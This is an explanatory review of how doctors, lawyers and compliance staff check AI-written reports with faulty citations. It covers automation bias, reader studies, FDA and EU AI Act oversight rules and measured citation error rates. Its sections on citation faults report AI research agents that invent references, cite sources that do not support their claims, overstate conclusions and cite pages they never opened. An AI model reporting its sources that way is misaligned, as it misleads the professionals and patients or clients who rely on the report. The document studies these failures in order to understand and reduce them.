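# How Professionals Respond to Polished AI-Written Reports with Wrong Citations

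## The professional as the final check on an AI-written report

Professionals in medicine, law and finance now read, edit and sign reports written by AI systems. These reports are usually well organised and cite sources such as clinical guidelines, court judgments and regulations, but some of the citations are wrong. Psychologists, medical researchers and legal scholars have studied how people respond to faulty machine output, and regulators in the United States and the European Union have written rules that assume a competent reader will catch the errors.

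These reports are written by large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. The model does not look up sources as it predicts, so it can produce a correctly formatted reference the same way it produces a grammatical sentence, without checking that the source exists. Many products therefore add retrieval, in which software first searches a collection of documents, such as a legal database or the open web, and the model then writes its answer from the passages found and links its sentences to them. Retrieval improves accuracy, but according to *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), false statements persist because the model still composes by prediction and because the documents can conflict or mislead. In February 2025, Google's AI search summary cited a real article about microscopic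 bees powering computers as fact, although the article was an April Fool's joke.

In a clinic, an AI-written report may be half a page on whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a particular antibiotic, with numbered links to a guideline and two trials. It may also be an AI draft, meaning text for a professional to edit, approve and sign, such as a discharge letter. A lawyer gets a research memo or draft brief that cites a case after each statement of law, often with a quotation from the judgment. A compliance department, which checks whether a firm follows the rules, typically gets a memo on whether a new regulation covers one of the firm's products, with references to the regulation, the regulator's guidance and internal policy. In each setting, the professional reads a claim with a reference beside it and either opens the source or accepts the claim without checking.

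### Accepting and rejecting machine output

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the lack of a prompt from it, over contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts how researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical software. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt came. A lawyer who files an AI-written memo without noticing that it leaves out the controlling case has made an error of omission.

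Experimenters cannot directly observe a reader's tendency to rely on AI too much or too little, so they count decisions. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that readers accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs that readers reject. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with counts from an invented example.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
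| **AI output is right** (90 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 81 | Under-reliance: 9 |
| **AI output is wrong** (10 cases) | Over-reliance: 8 | Appropriate rejection: 2 |

Suppose a pharmacist answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs are safe together. Working alone, the pharmacist gets 70 right, while an AI system gets 90 right. With the system's answers on the screen, the pharmacist accepts 81 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the pharmacist now gets 81 + 2 = 83 right, and accuracy rises by 13 percentage points. The pharmacist accepted 8 of the system's 10 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 80%.

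Both figures are correct, and a short formula shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are right, *u* the rate of under-reliance and *o* the rate of over-reliance. For yes-or-no questions,

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

Over-reliance lowers overall accuracy only when the system is wrong, so its effect shrinks as the system improves. If the system is right 98 times in 100, a reader who catches every wrong output and a reader who catches none differ by only two percentage points in overall accuracy. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would barely notice that the second reader was catching no errors.

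The pharmacist in the example scored 83 but would have scored 90 by accepting everything, because in rejecting eleven answers the pharmacist corrected two errors and introduced nine. A human check on yes-or-no answers like these raises accuracy above the machine's own only if the reader corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, and that becomes harder as the machine gets better. A check that lowers the total score can still be worth having if the errors it catches are much more harmful than the ones it adds. In a written report, rejecting a bad reference does not supply a good one, and the reader still has to find out whether the claim is true.

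### How a reader study isolates the effect of advice

If the pharmacist's unaided accuracy is also 70% on the ten questions that the system gets wrong, the pharmacist would have answered three of them incorrectly without the advice, so the advice accounts for only five of the eight accepted errors. Researchers can measure this effect with a reader study, an experiment in which professionals judge the same cases with and without a machine's advice, and their judgments are compared with known correct answers.

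The researchers start with cases whose answers they have established independently, for instance by biopsy or by an expert panel. In a paired design, each reader judges every case twice, once with advice and once without, some weeks apart so that memory fades. In a parallel design, they randomly assign each reader to judge the cases either with or without advice. The researchers then split the results by whether the advice was right, because an overall score would mix the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice.

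Wrong advice from a good system is rare, so experimenters usually add it deliberately. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In a randomised trial with 44 physicians, one group received a language model's suggestions unaltered, and the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases. The trial had no group working unaided, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with the bad advice than they would have with none.

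Experiments that plant errors differ from routine practice. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depends on the reading. Sánchez therefore treats the mammography result as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't use it to estimate the size of the effect in routine screening. Trials in live care avoid these problems but make it harder to measure responses to wrong advice. In the Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. This is strong evidence of a benefit, but a detection rate doesn't show how often radiologists followed the system when it was wrong.

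Another limitation is that the studies Sánchez relies on for automation bias test wrong answers or missed findings rather than wrong citations. A claim with a wrong citation may be true but unsupported, and the reader has to open another document to find the evidence of the error.

### Rules that depend on the reader

In American medicine, whether a health professional can check software's recommendations helps determine whether that software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and so from device regulation, if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals; it must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies; and it must support a health professional's decision or offer that professional recommendations. Under Criterion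 4, it must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation. The clinician's judgment therefore replaces some of the scrutiny that the regulator would otherwise apply.

FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the criterion. Developers should explain in plain language what the software is for, what data went into it, how they validated it, and what is missing or unexpected in the particular patient's information. They should also identify the underlying sources and put the most decision-relevant information first so that clinicians are not overwhelmed. For drug-interaction alerts, FDA recommends a direct link to a trusted, up-to-date source. One of its examples, which resembles an AI draft, is software that turns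 a radiologist's findings into a proposed report summary with a diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review, revise and finalise.

Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. In a commentary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the agency moved this limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 without settling when a decision counts as time-critical. This matters for written reports because a clinician with four minutes between patients is not handling an emergency but may still have no time to open three papers. FDA says little about whether clinicians use the information they are given, beyond noting that some developers may need to run usability tests.

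Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that develop these systems to supply them in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no such rule for written reports.

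Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it puts the duty in the right place. Workload, fatigue, training and the working environment all contribute to automation bias, and the deployer, meaning the hospital or court that uses the system, largely controls them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, who may meet it with an on-screen notice. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider anxious to comply could design a system that casts doubt on its own output, leading to under-reliance, where readers reject good answers. Enforcement is also hard because proving that bias occurred requires knowing what the right decision was, and courts and hospital wards often lack the answer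 key that a reader study has.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, including the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

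The article will also not apply to many AI-written reports. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a tool as high-risk if it drafts a judge's reasoning or analyses the facts of a case to select precedents for the judge, but not if it only runs a plain keyword search. The category covers tools for judicial authorities and for alternative dispute resolution, and none of the Commission's examples is a tool that a law firm uses to draft its own briefs.

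American lawyers are responsible for checking the AI-written work they sign. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, an advisory interpretation of its model rules of conduct, on which states base their own binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without appropriate independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in the set. Before submitting anything to a court, however, the lawyer must review the output, including citations, and correct its errors. Judges have sanctioned lawyers who did not. The opinion also allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing a draft, so the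 cost of checking can fall on the client.

Compliance officers and auditors have their own professional duties when they sign reports. Under negligence law, Sánchez notes, a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, beyond the fact that a machine produced it.

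Some of the people who carry this responsibility want developers to share it. FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August and asked for public comment. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups responded by pressing the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of such devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

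For now, checking the report is left to the reader, and regulators have no agreed way to tell whether that check works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. The American and European rules on software give professionals, at most, the opportunity to check. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to check, but it does not give them the time or skill to do so. It is an empirical question whether professionals can detect a wrong reference in a well-written report, and whether they look for one in an ordinary working day.

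## How citations in AI-written reports go wrong

An AI system can either write a citation from memory, by predicting likely words, or cite a document that a search has just supplied. A quick database search reveals some of the resulting errors, but a reader can miss others even after opening the source and finding the quoted sentence in it.

### Writing a citation from memory

Suppose a doctor switches off a chatbot's web search and asks for recent trials on lowering pressure inside the skull. The model predicts each reference piece by piece, starting with a surname common in papers on the subject, then a title in the field's usual vocabulary, a likely journal, and a year and page numbers in the correct format. The model usually gets a famous trial's reference right because it appeared many times in the training text. When the trial is obscure, the pieces are still plausible, but the finished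 reference may combine a real author and a real journal with a made-up title.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models for references in 40 fields of computer science, and the results fit this account. The references that recurred most often across runs were well-known papers. The share of invalid references rose with the stated year of publication, from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. New papers have had little time to accumulate mentions in training text, and some came out after training ended.

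Models seldom leave out a reference that they cannot complete reliably. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, give training as one reason. Developers tune models on human ratings, and raters favour confident, complete answers. Telling models not to fabricate references helps only partly. All three models that Seifi and Seyfi tested with this instruction still fabricated some.

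### Writing a citation from retrieved documents

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) describes how retrieval works in Ai2 Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. The system first rewrites the user's question as two searches. One matches keywords against about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for similar meaning in short extracts from more than 12 million full papers. Ranking software picks the 50 most relevant passages. The system then takes quotations from them, sorts the quotations by theme and writes a section on each theme, with clickable citations.

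Errors can enter at every step. The search may return the wrong document, especially in law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues explain in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that most systems judge relevance by similarity of wording, but a passage with similar wording may come from another state or an earlier period. The extract selected from a document may then omit the limits of a finding. For example, a 500-word extract may include a trial's result but not the paragraph on which patients the trial excluded. When the model writes the answer, it may follow its training where the retrieved text disagrees, or cite one document for another's finding.

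Asta can also cite papers mentioned in the extracts it retrieves, even though it may have only their abstracts. In one run on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's impact, it classed 30 papers as relevant and cited 40. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it the same ten questions again four days later, the lists of cited papers changed noticeably, so a colleague who reran a question to check a report could get different sources.

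Deep-research agents, which run many searches on their own and write a long report, do not always open the pages they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that one system, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Agents may also skip searching altogether. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three models ten biomedical search tools and many unsolved research questions. On one of the harder sets of questions, two of the models used no tools more than 60% of the time, and either declined to answer or wrote from memory. A product that advertises retrieval can therefore return citations from memory, and the reader cannot distinguish them from retrieved ones on the page.

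### Five faults, from the easiest to see to the hardest

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes two levels of automated checking. The first compares a reference's details with a database, and the second compares the claim with the text of the source. The second check also takes a human reader much longer than the first, and some faults can't be identified from the source alone.

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, and a search will usually expose it. A 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu and colleagues could not find the cited work in the major databases.

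A reference can also have wrong bibliographic details. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawsuit in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number of another case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Anyone who looks up the number can see the mismatch. A wrong page number is harder to catch, because the reader needs a copy of the judgment with the official page numbers. People made such mistakes long before chatbots, so a wrong detail does not prove that a machine wrote the reference.

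An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim. One model in Jeong's study reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and gave an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The identifier led to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, although the efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model had named the right trial. Anyone who opens that study can see it is irrelevant, but a source on the right subject takes longer to rule out. In a 2025 brief, a lawyer cited the Pennsylvania case *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must prove about a defamatory statement. According to Liu and colleagues, the judgment contains no such ruling, but a reader would have to go through it to confirm that.

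Dropped qualifications are even harder to notice, because the source does support part of the claim. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking research reports, includes a constructed example in which persistence goes from being "among the factors" associated with language learners' listening scores to being the "primary factor". Singha Roy and colleagues found a real case in a report which concluded that one design for image-generating AI looked more promising than its main rival. A paper cited in the report showed that human judges preferred the first design, but also that it scored lower on an automated benchmark. A reader who opened that paper to confirm the conclusion could find the favourable result and stop there.

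Citations to law or guidance that is no longer in force are often the hardest errors to spot, because the source may contain exactly what the report attributes to it. Magesh and colleagues recorded Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool with retrieval, giving the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A reader who opened the judgment would find the standard there. Only a citator, a tool that lists later decisions affecting a case, would show that it no longer applies. Models answering without retrieval make the same mistake. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied a doctrine that the Supreme Court had overruled a month after the model's training data ended.

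Sometimes the source's own text shows that it doesn't apply. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, found an AI answer that relied on a Michigan benefits rule covering only claims from before October 2000. The rule states that date limit and remains in the state's code for historical reference. Clinical guidelines pose a similar problem when an old edition stays online after a new one replaces it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of court. By that test, a citation to a real, accurately quoted case can still be faulty.

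### How often models fabricate sources from memory

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for anything from a misspelt author's name to an invented trial, so published rates can be compared only when the studies define it the same way.

On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. They used the paid web interfaces with search switched off and asked for papers from 2020 or later. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced which reference, checked all 300. They found 165 inaccurate (55.0%), of which 85 were fabricated (28.3% of all 300), 35 had a major error such as the wrong journal, and 45 had only a minor error such as a typo. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50%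 for Grok-4.

Of the 85 fabricated references, 46 had no identifier and 36 had a wrong or broken one. The other three had an identifier that resolved, so a reader who only clicked the link would have found a real record. The test was hard because it combined a narrow specialty with recent papers. The researchers ran each prompt only once.

*GhostCite* covers far more references but older models, released between December 2024 and September 2025. Xu and colleagues collected 331,809 references and classed 50.29% as invalid, meaning that neither databases nor a web search returned a closely matching title. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, at 14.23%, Tencent's Hunyuan had the highest, at 94.93%, and GPT-5's was 50.92%. A manual check of 400 references classed as invalid confirmed that 392 were. The researchers asked the models to list references on a field, not to support an argument, and they present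 the rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate for everyday use. They also examined 56,381 published conference papers and found at least one invalid citation in 604 (1.07%).

Liu and colleagues tested whether hallucinated citations are becoming less common by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A real case cited for the wrong proposition counted as correct, so these rates understate the total error rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

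That series stops in late 2025, and a more recent test shows much lower rates for the best models. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tests 33 models on Thai law and checks every cited section against a collection of statutes. When the models worked from memory, the rate of invented sections was at or near 0% for the 13 proprietary models and about 20% for some small models. Models are probably less likely to invent statute sections than journal articles, because a model that names the right law and picks a plausible section number will often cite a section that exists, whether or not it is relevant.

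### How much fabrication retrieval removes

The best evidence that retrieval prevents fabrication comes from medicine. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that uses retrieval. They examined all 4,979 citations, confirmed none as fabricated and found three attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the clinical claims.

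A smaller comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, had similar results for questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. The reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Gemini-2.5-Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references only named a guideline, without the details needed to find it.

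General-purpose models with search tools can also do well. In Jeong's study, only about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) had an identifier that led nowhere. But one of the three models, GLM-5.1, fabricated about 15% of the relatively few identifiers it gave. Most of the fabricated ones were clinical-trial numbers it had written from memory.

Other results show that access to search is not enough to prevent fabrication. Xu and colleagues ran their models with and without online search and found no consistent effect on fabrication rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025. To separate invented addresses from pages that had gone offline, it classed an address as hallucinated only if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive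 of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were hallucinated. The pooled rate was 10.7% for deep-research agents and 4.8% for models with simpler search.

The two agents differed even more, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may limit its citations more strictly to pages it has visited, although they could not inspect either system. An invented address is less serious than an invented source, because the document may exist at a different address. Retrieval therefore appears to prevent most fabrication when the product ties each citation to a document it has fetched, but much less when the model can write the reference itself.

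### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Tests of legal research tools provided early evidence that AI tools can still produce unsupported citations when they retrieve sources. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In a preregistered 2024 study, Magesh and colleagues ran more than 200 legal queries and found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. They counted both false statements and false claims that a source supports a statement as hallucinations. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of queries in the same test, according to LLRX.

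The tools have changed since, and later tests have measured different things. LLRX reports that in July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI found legal tools 78% to 81% accurate on research questions, and ChatGPT with web search 80% accurate. Afane and colleagues later tested newer survey tools from the same two publishers on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI wrongly answered that Alaska could deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited real provisions on other matters. Some of the researchers had helped build a competing tool, which scored 83%. They corrected gaps in the official answer key only for that tool, so the commercial scores may be somewhat too low.

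In medicine, Jeong checked whether the cited papers existed and whether they supported the claims. An AI judge compared each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract. Of 4,649 real citations, it rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second AI judge from a different developer found 10.6% unsupported. A small recheck against full texts gave 16.1%, while human reviewers without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the AI judges. No panel of clinicians has checked the results, so the range of 10% to 16% is provisional, but even its lower end is about 15 times the fabrication rate.

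*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared deep-research reports on general subjects from 14 models, using 130 queries. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited pages supported far fewer of the claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make, the share of supported claims fell, although links still worked and led to relevant pages.

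| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different sources as the number of sources grows. Their method may exaggerate the problem. An AI judge assessed the citations, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some of the failures may be sentences the citation was never meant to cover.

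In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published a newer test of whether reports drop the qualifications in their sources. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems on four sets of questions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 materially overstated 23% to 32% of their conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. These figures aren't comparable with Jeong's, which are shares of citations, because each conclusion may draw on many sources.

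Better searching alone would not fix this. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave six systems the relevant papers directly and asked whether anyone had already studied a given question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match. The sample is small, but the systems overstated what was in papers they had been given.

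Retrieval can also introduce sources that have little to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026), a paper on research agents for business studies, audited twenty outputs from each system. One system, InternAgent-1.5, had only five fabricated references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields.

In the better products, then, retrieval removes most fabricated citations but leaves unsupported ones, and more retrieval may add to them. At the rates from Jeong's first judge, a report with 40 citations would contain about six that do not support their claims and about 19 that support them only in part. If the errors fell at random, only about one such report in four would contain a fabricated citation. A reader who checked only that every source exists would catch any fabricated citation but miss the roughly 25 that fail to fully support their claims.

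## Why fluent text with references is believed

Until readers open a source, they can judge a report's quality only from the report itself, by how easily it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it cites anything. When people write reports, these features are some evidence of quality, since a clear and well-referenced memo usually takes knowledge and effort. A language model can produce all of them with almost no effort from the user, even when the content is wrong. Researchers have tested whether readers take that into account, but mostly on members of the public, who know less about the subject than a doctor or lawyer reading in their own field.

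### Ease of reading

Fluency is how easily a text reads. Psychologists propose that people treat this ease as evidence of truth because statements that take little effort to process feel familiar, and familiar statements are often true. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, an essay on language models, credits Reber and Schwarz with showing in 1999 that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to process. Their experiment varied the legibility of short statements, so it supports the mechanism but did not test it on anything like a polished legal memo.

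*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study of AI search products, found that crowd workers rated answers highly despite poor citations. The four products tested averaged between 4.40 and 4.59 out of 5 for fluency and between 4.34 and 4.62 for usefulness, and they ranked in the same order on both scales. Yet many statements lacked a supporting citation, and many citations did not support the statement beside them. Answers with more accurate citations tended to score lower for usefulness. The paper suggests that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less helpful. The raters may therefore have disliked the copied text without noticing the citations. The study did not vary fluency while keeping the content fixed, so the ratings don't establish that smooth writing hid the faults.

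Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, have designed an experiment with experts that would fill this gap. Each expert would use an AI decision-support system whose analysis contains the same planted logical error. Some would get the analysis in eloquent prose and others in plainer prose, and the researchers would compare how well the two groups detect the error. Drawing on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive judgment from slow, analytical judgment, they expect smooth wording to keep experts in the quick mode. They also expect the effect to be stronger when the style matches what a profession is used to reading, because a memo that reads like a good memo can seem well reasoned when it isn't.

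They have published the design but no results. Even a clear result would apply only indirectly to wrong citations, which an expert often cannot find by reading more carefully.

### Length

A longer explanation gives a reader more to check, but the reader may also take its length as a sign that the writer knows more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 179 US residents, part of a sample of 301 from an online research panel. Each participant saw 40 questions, either academic multiple-choice or trivia, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came with long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones, with a median of 24 to 34, or none. The version without an explanation had a median of nine words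 and gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, was over 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference, but it does not measure how large the difference is.

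Long explanations did not help participants recognise errors. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, participants had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare answers, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between 54% and 57% is too small to treat as real.

These participants had little else to judge by. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A cardiologist reading about heart drugs is in a much better position. But a cardiologist can't check a reference to an unfamiliar trial from memory, and in that respect is closer to the people in the experiment.

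*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) found a similar preference outside the laboratory. Visitors to a public website typed a question, received answers from two unnamed AI search systems and voted for the better one. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. Longer answers won more often, although the association was less than half as strong for simple factual questions. The voters were asking their own questions, so some may have chosen the longer answer because they needed the detail.

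The amount of information also appears to matter in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and others in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which suggests that much of its advantage came from supplying more information faster. The professionals in this experiment did the persuading, so it did not test whether a professional audience is harder to persuade.

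Longer explanations do not always mislead. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with one of four kinds of AI support. Those shown explanations written by a language model agreed most often with its right answers and also recovered most often from its wrong ones.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
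|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The likely reason for the improvement is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the question. A reader usually cannot check a cited claim in a clinical report from the report alone.

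### Confident tone

People usually take "I'm sure" from a colleague as a report of what the colleague knows. To test whether readers take a model's wording the same way, Steyvers and colleagues had the models in the experiment that varied length also open their explanations by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. With each of the three models, the Bayes factor was above 100 for every step from "not sure" to "sure".

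Trusting a model's wording would be sensible if it matched the model's real chance of being right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer as it generates text, and these probabilities were fairly informative, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations left out most of the information in the probabilities.

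The researchers then simulated a system that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings where the stated confidence matched the internal probability. In that subset, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were no more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, presumably because they knew an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one. A professional with relevant training might answer more accurately.

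In a small pilot, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six adults quiz questions with AI answers and a button that opened the cited source. Half of the citations were unrelated to the answer. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. This is a reason to run a larger experiment, but a pilot with six people and trivia questions can't provide an estimate of how a hedge would affect a pharmacist.

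### The presence of references

Two ideas explain why a reference might raise trust in a reader who never opens it. The first is social proof, the tendency to follow what other people appear to endorse. A numbered link suggests that somebody else supports the claim. The second comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who describes trusting someone as giving up the wish to monitor them. On this account, readers don't check the reference because knowing that they could is enough to reassure them.

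Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested both ideas in March 2024 on 303 people from an online panel. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others saw citations to pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

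Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. The evidence is reasonable for citations in general but weak for random ones, since 0.13 points is a small difference on a ten-point scale. They also analyze each person's roughly ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The citations appeared as plain numerals, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. Most participants therefore could not have known whether their citations were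 relevant, so some of the gap between relevant and random citations may come from chance differences between the groups.

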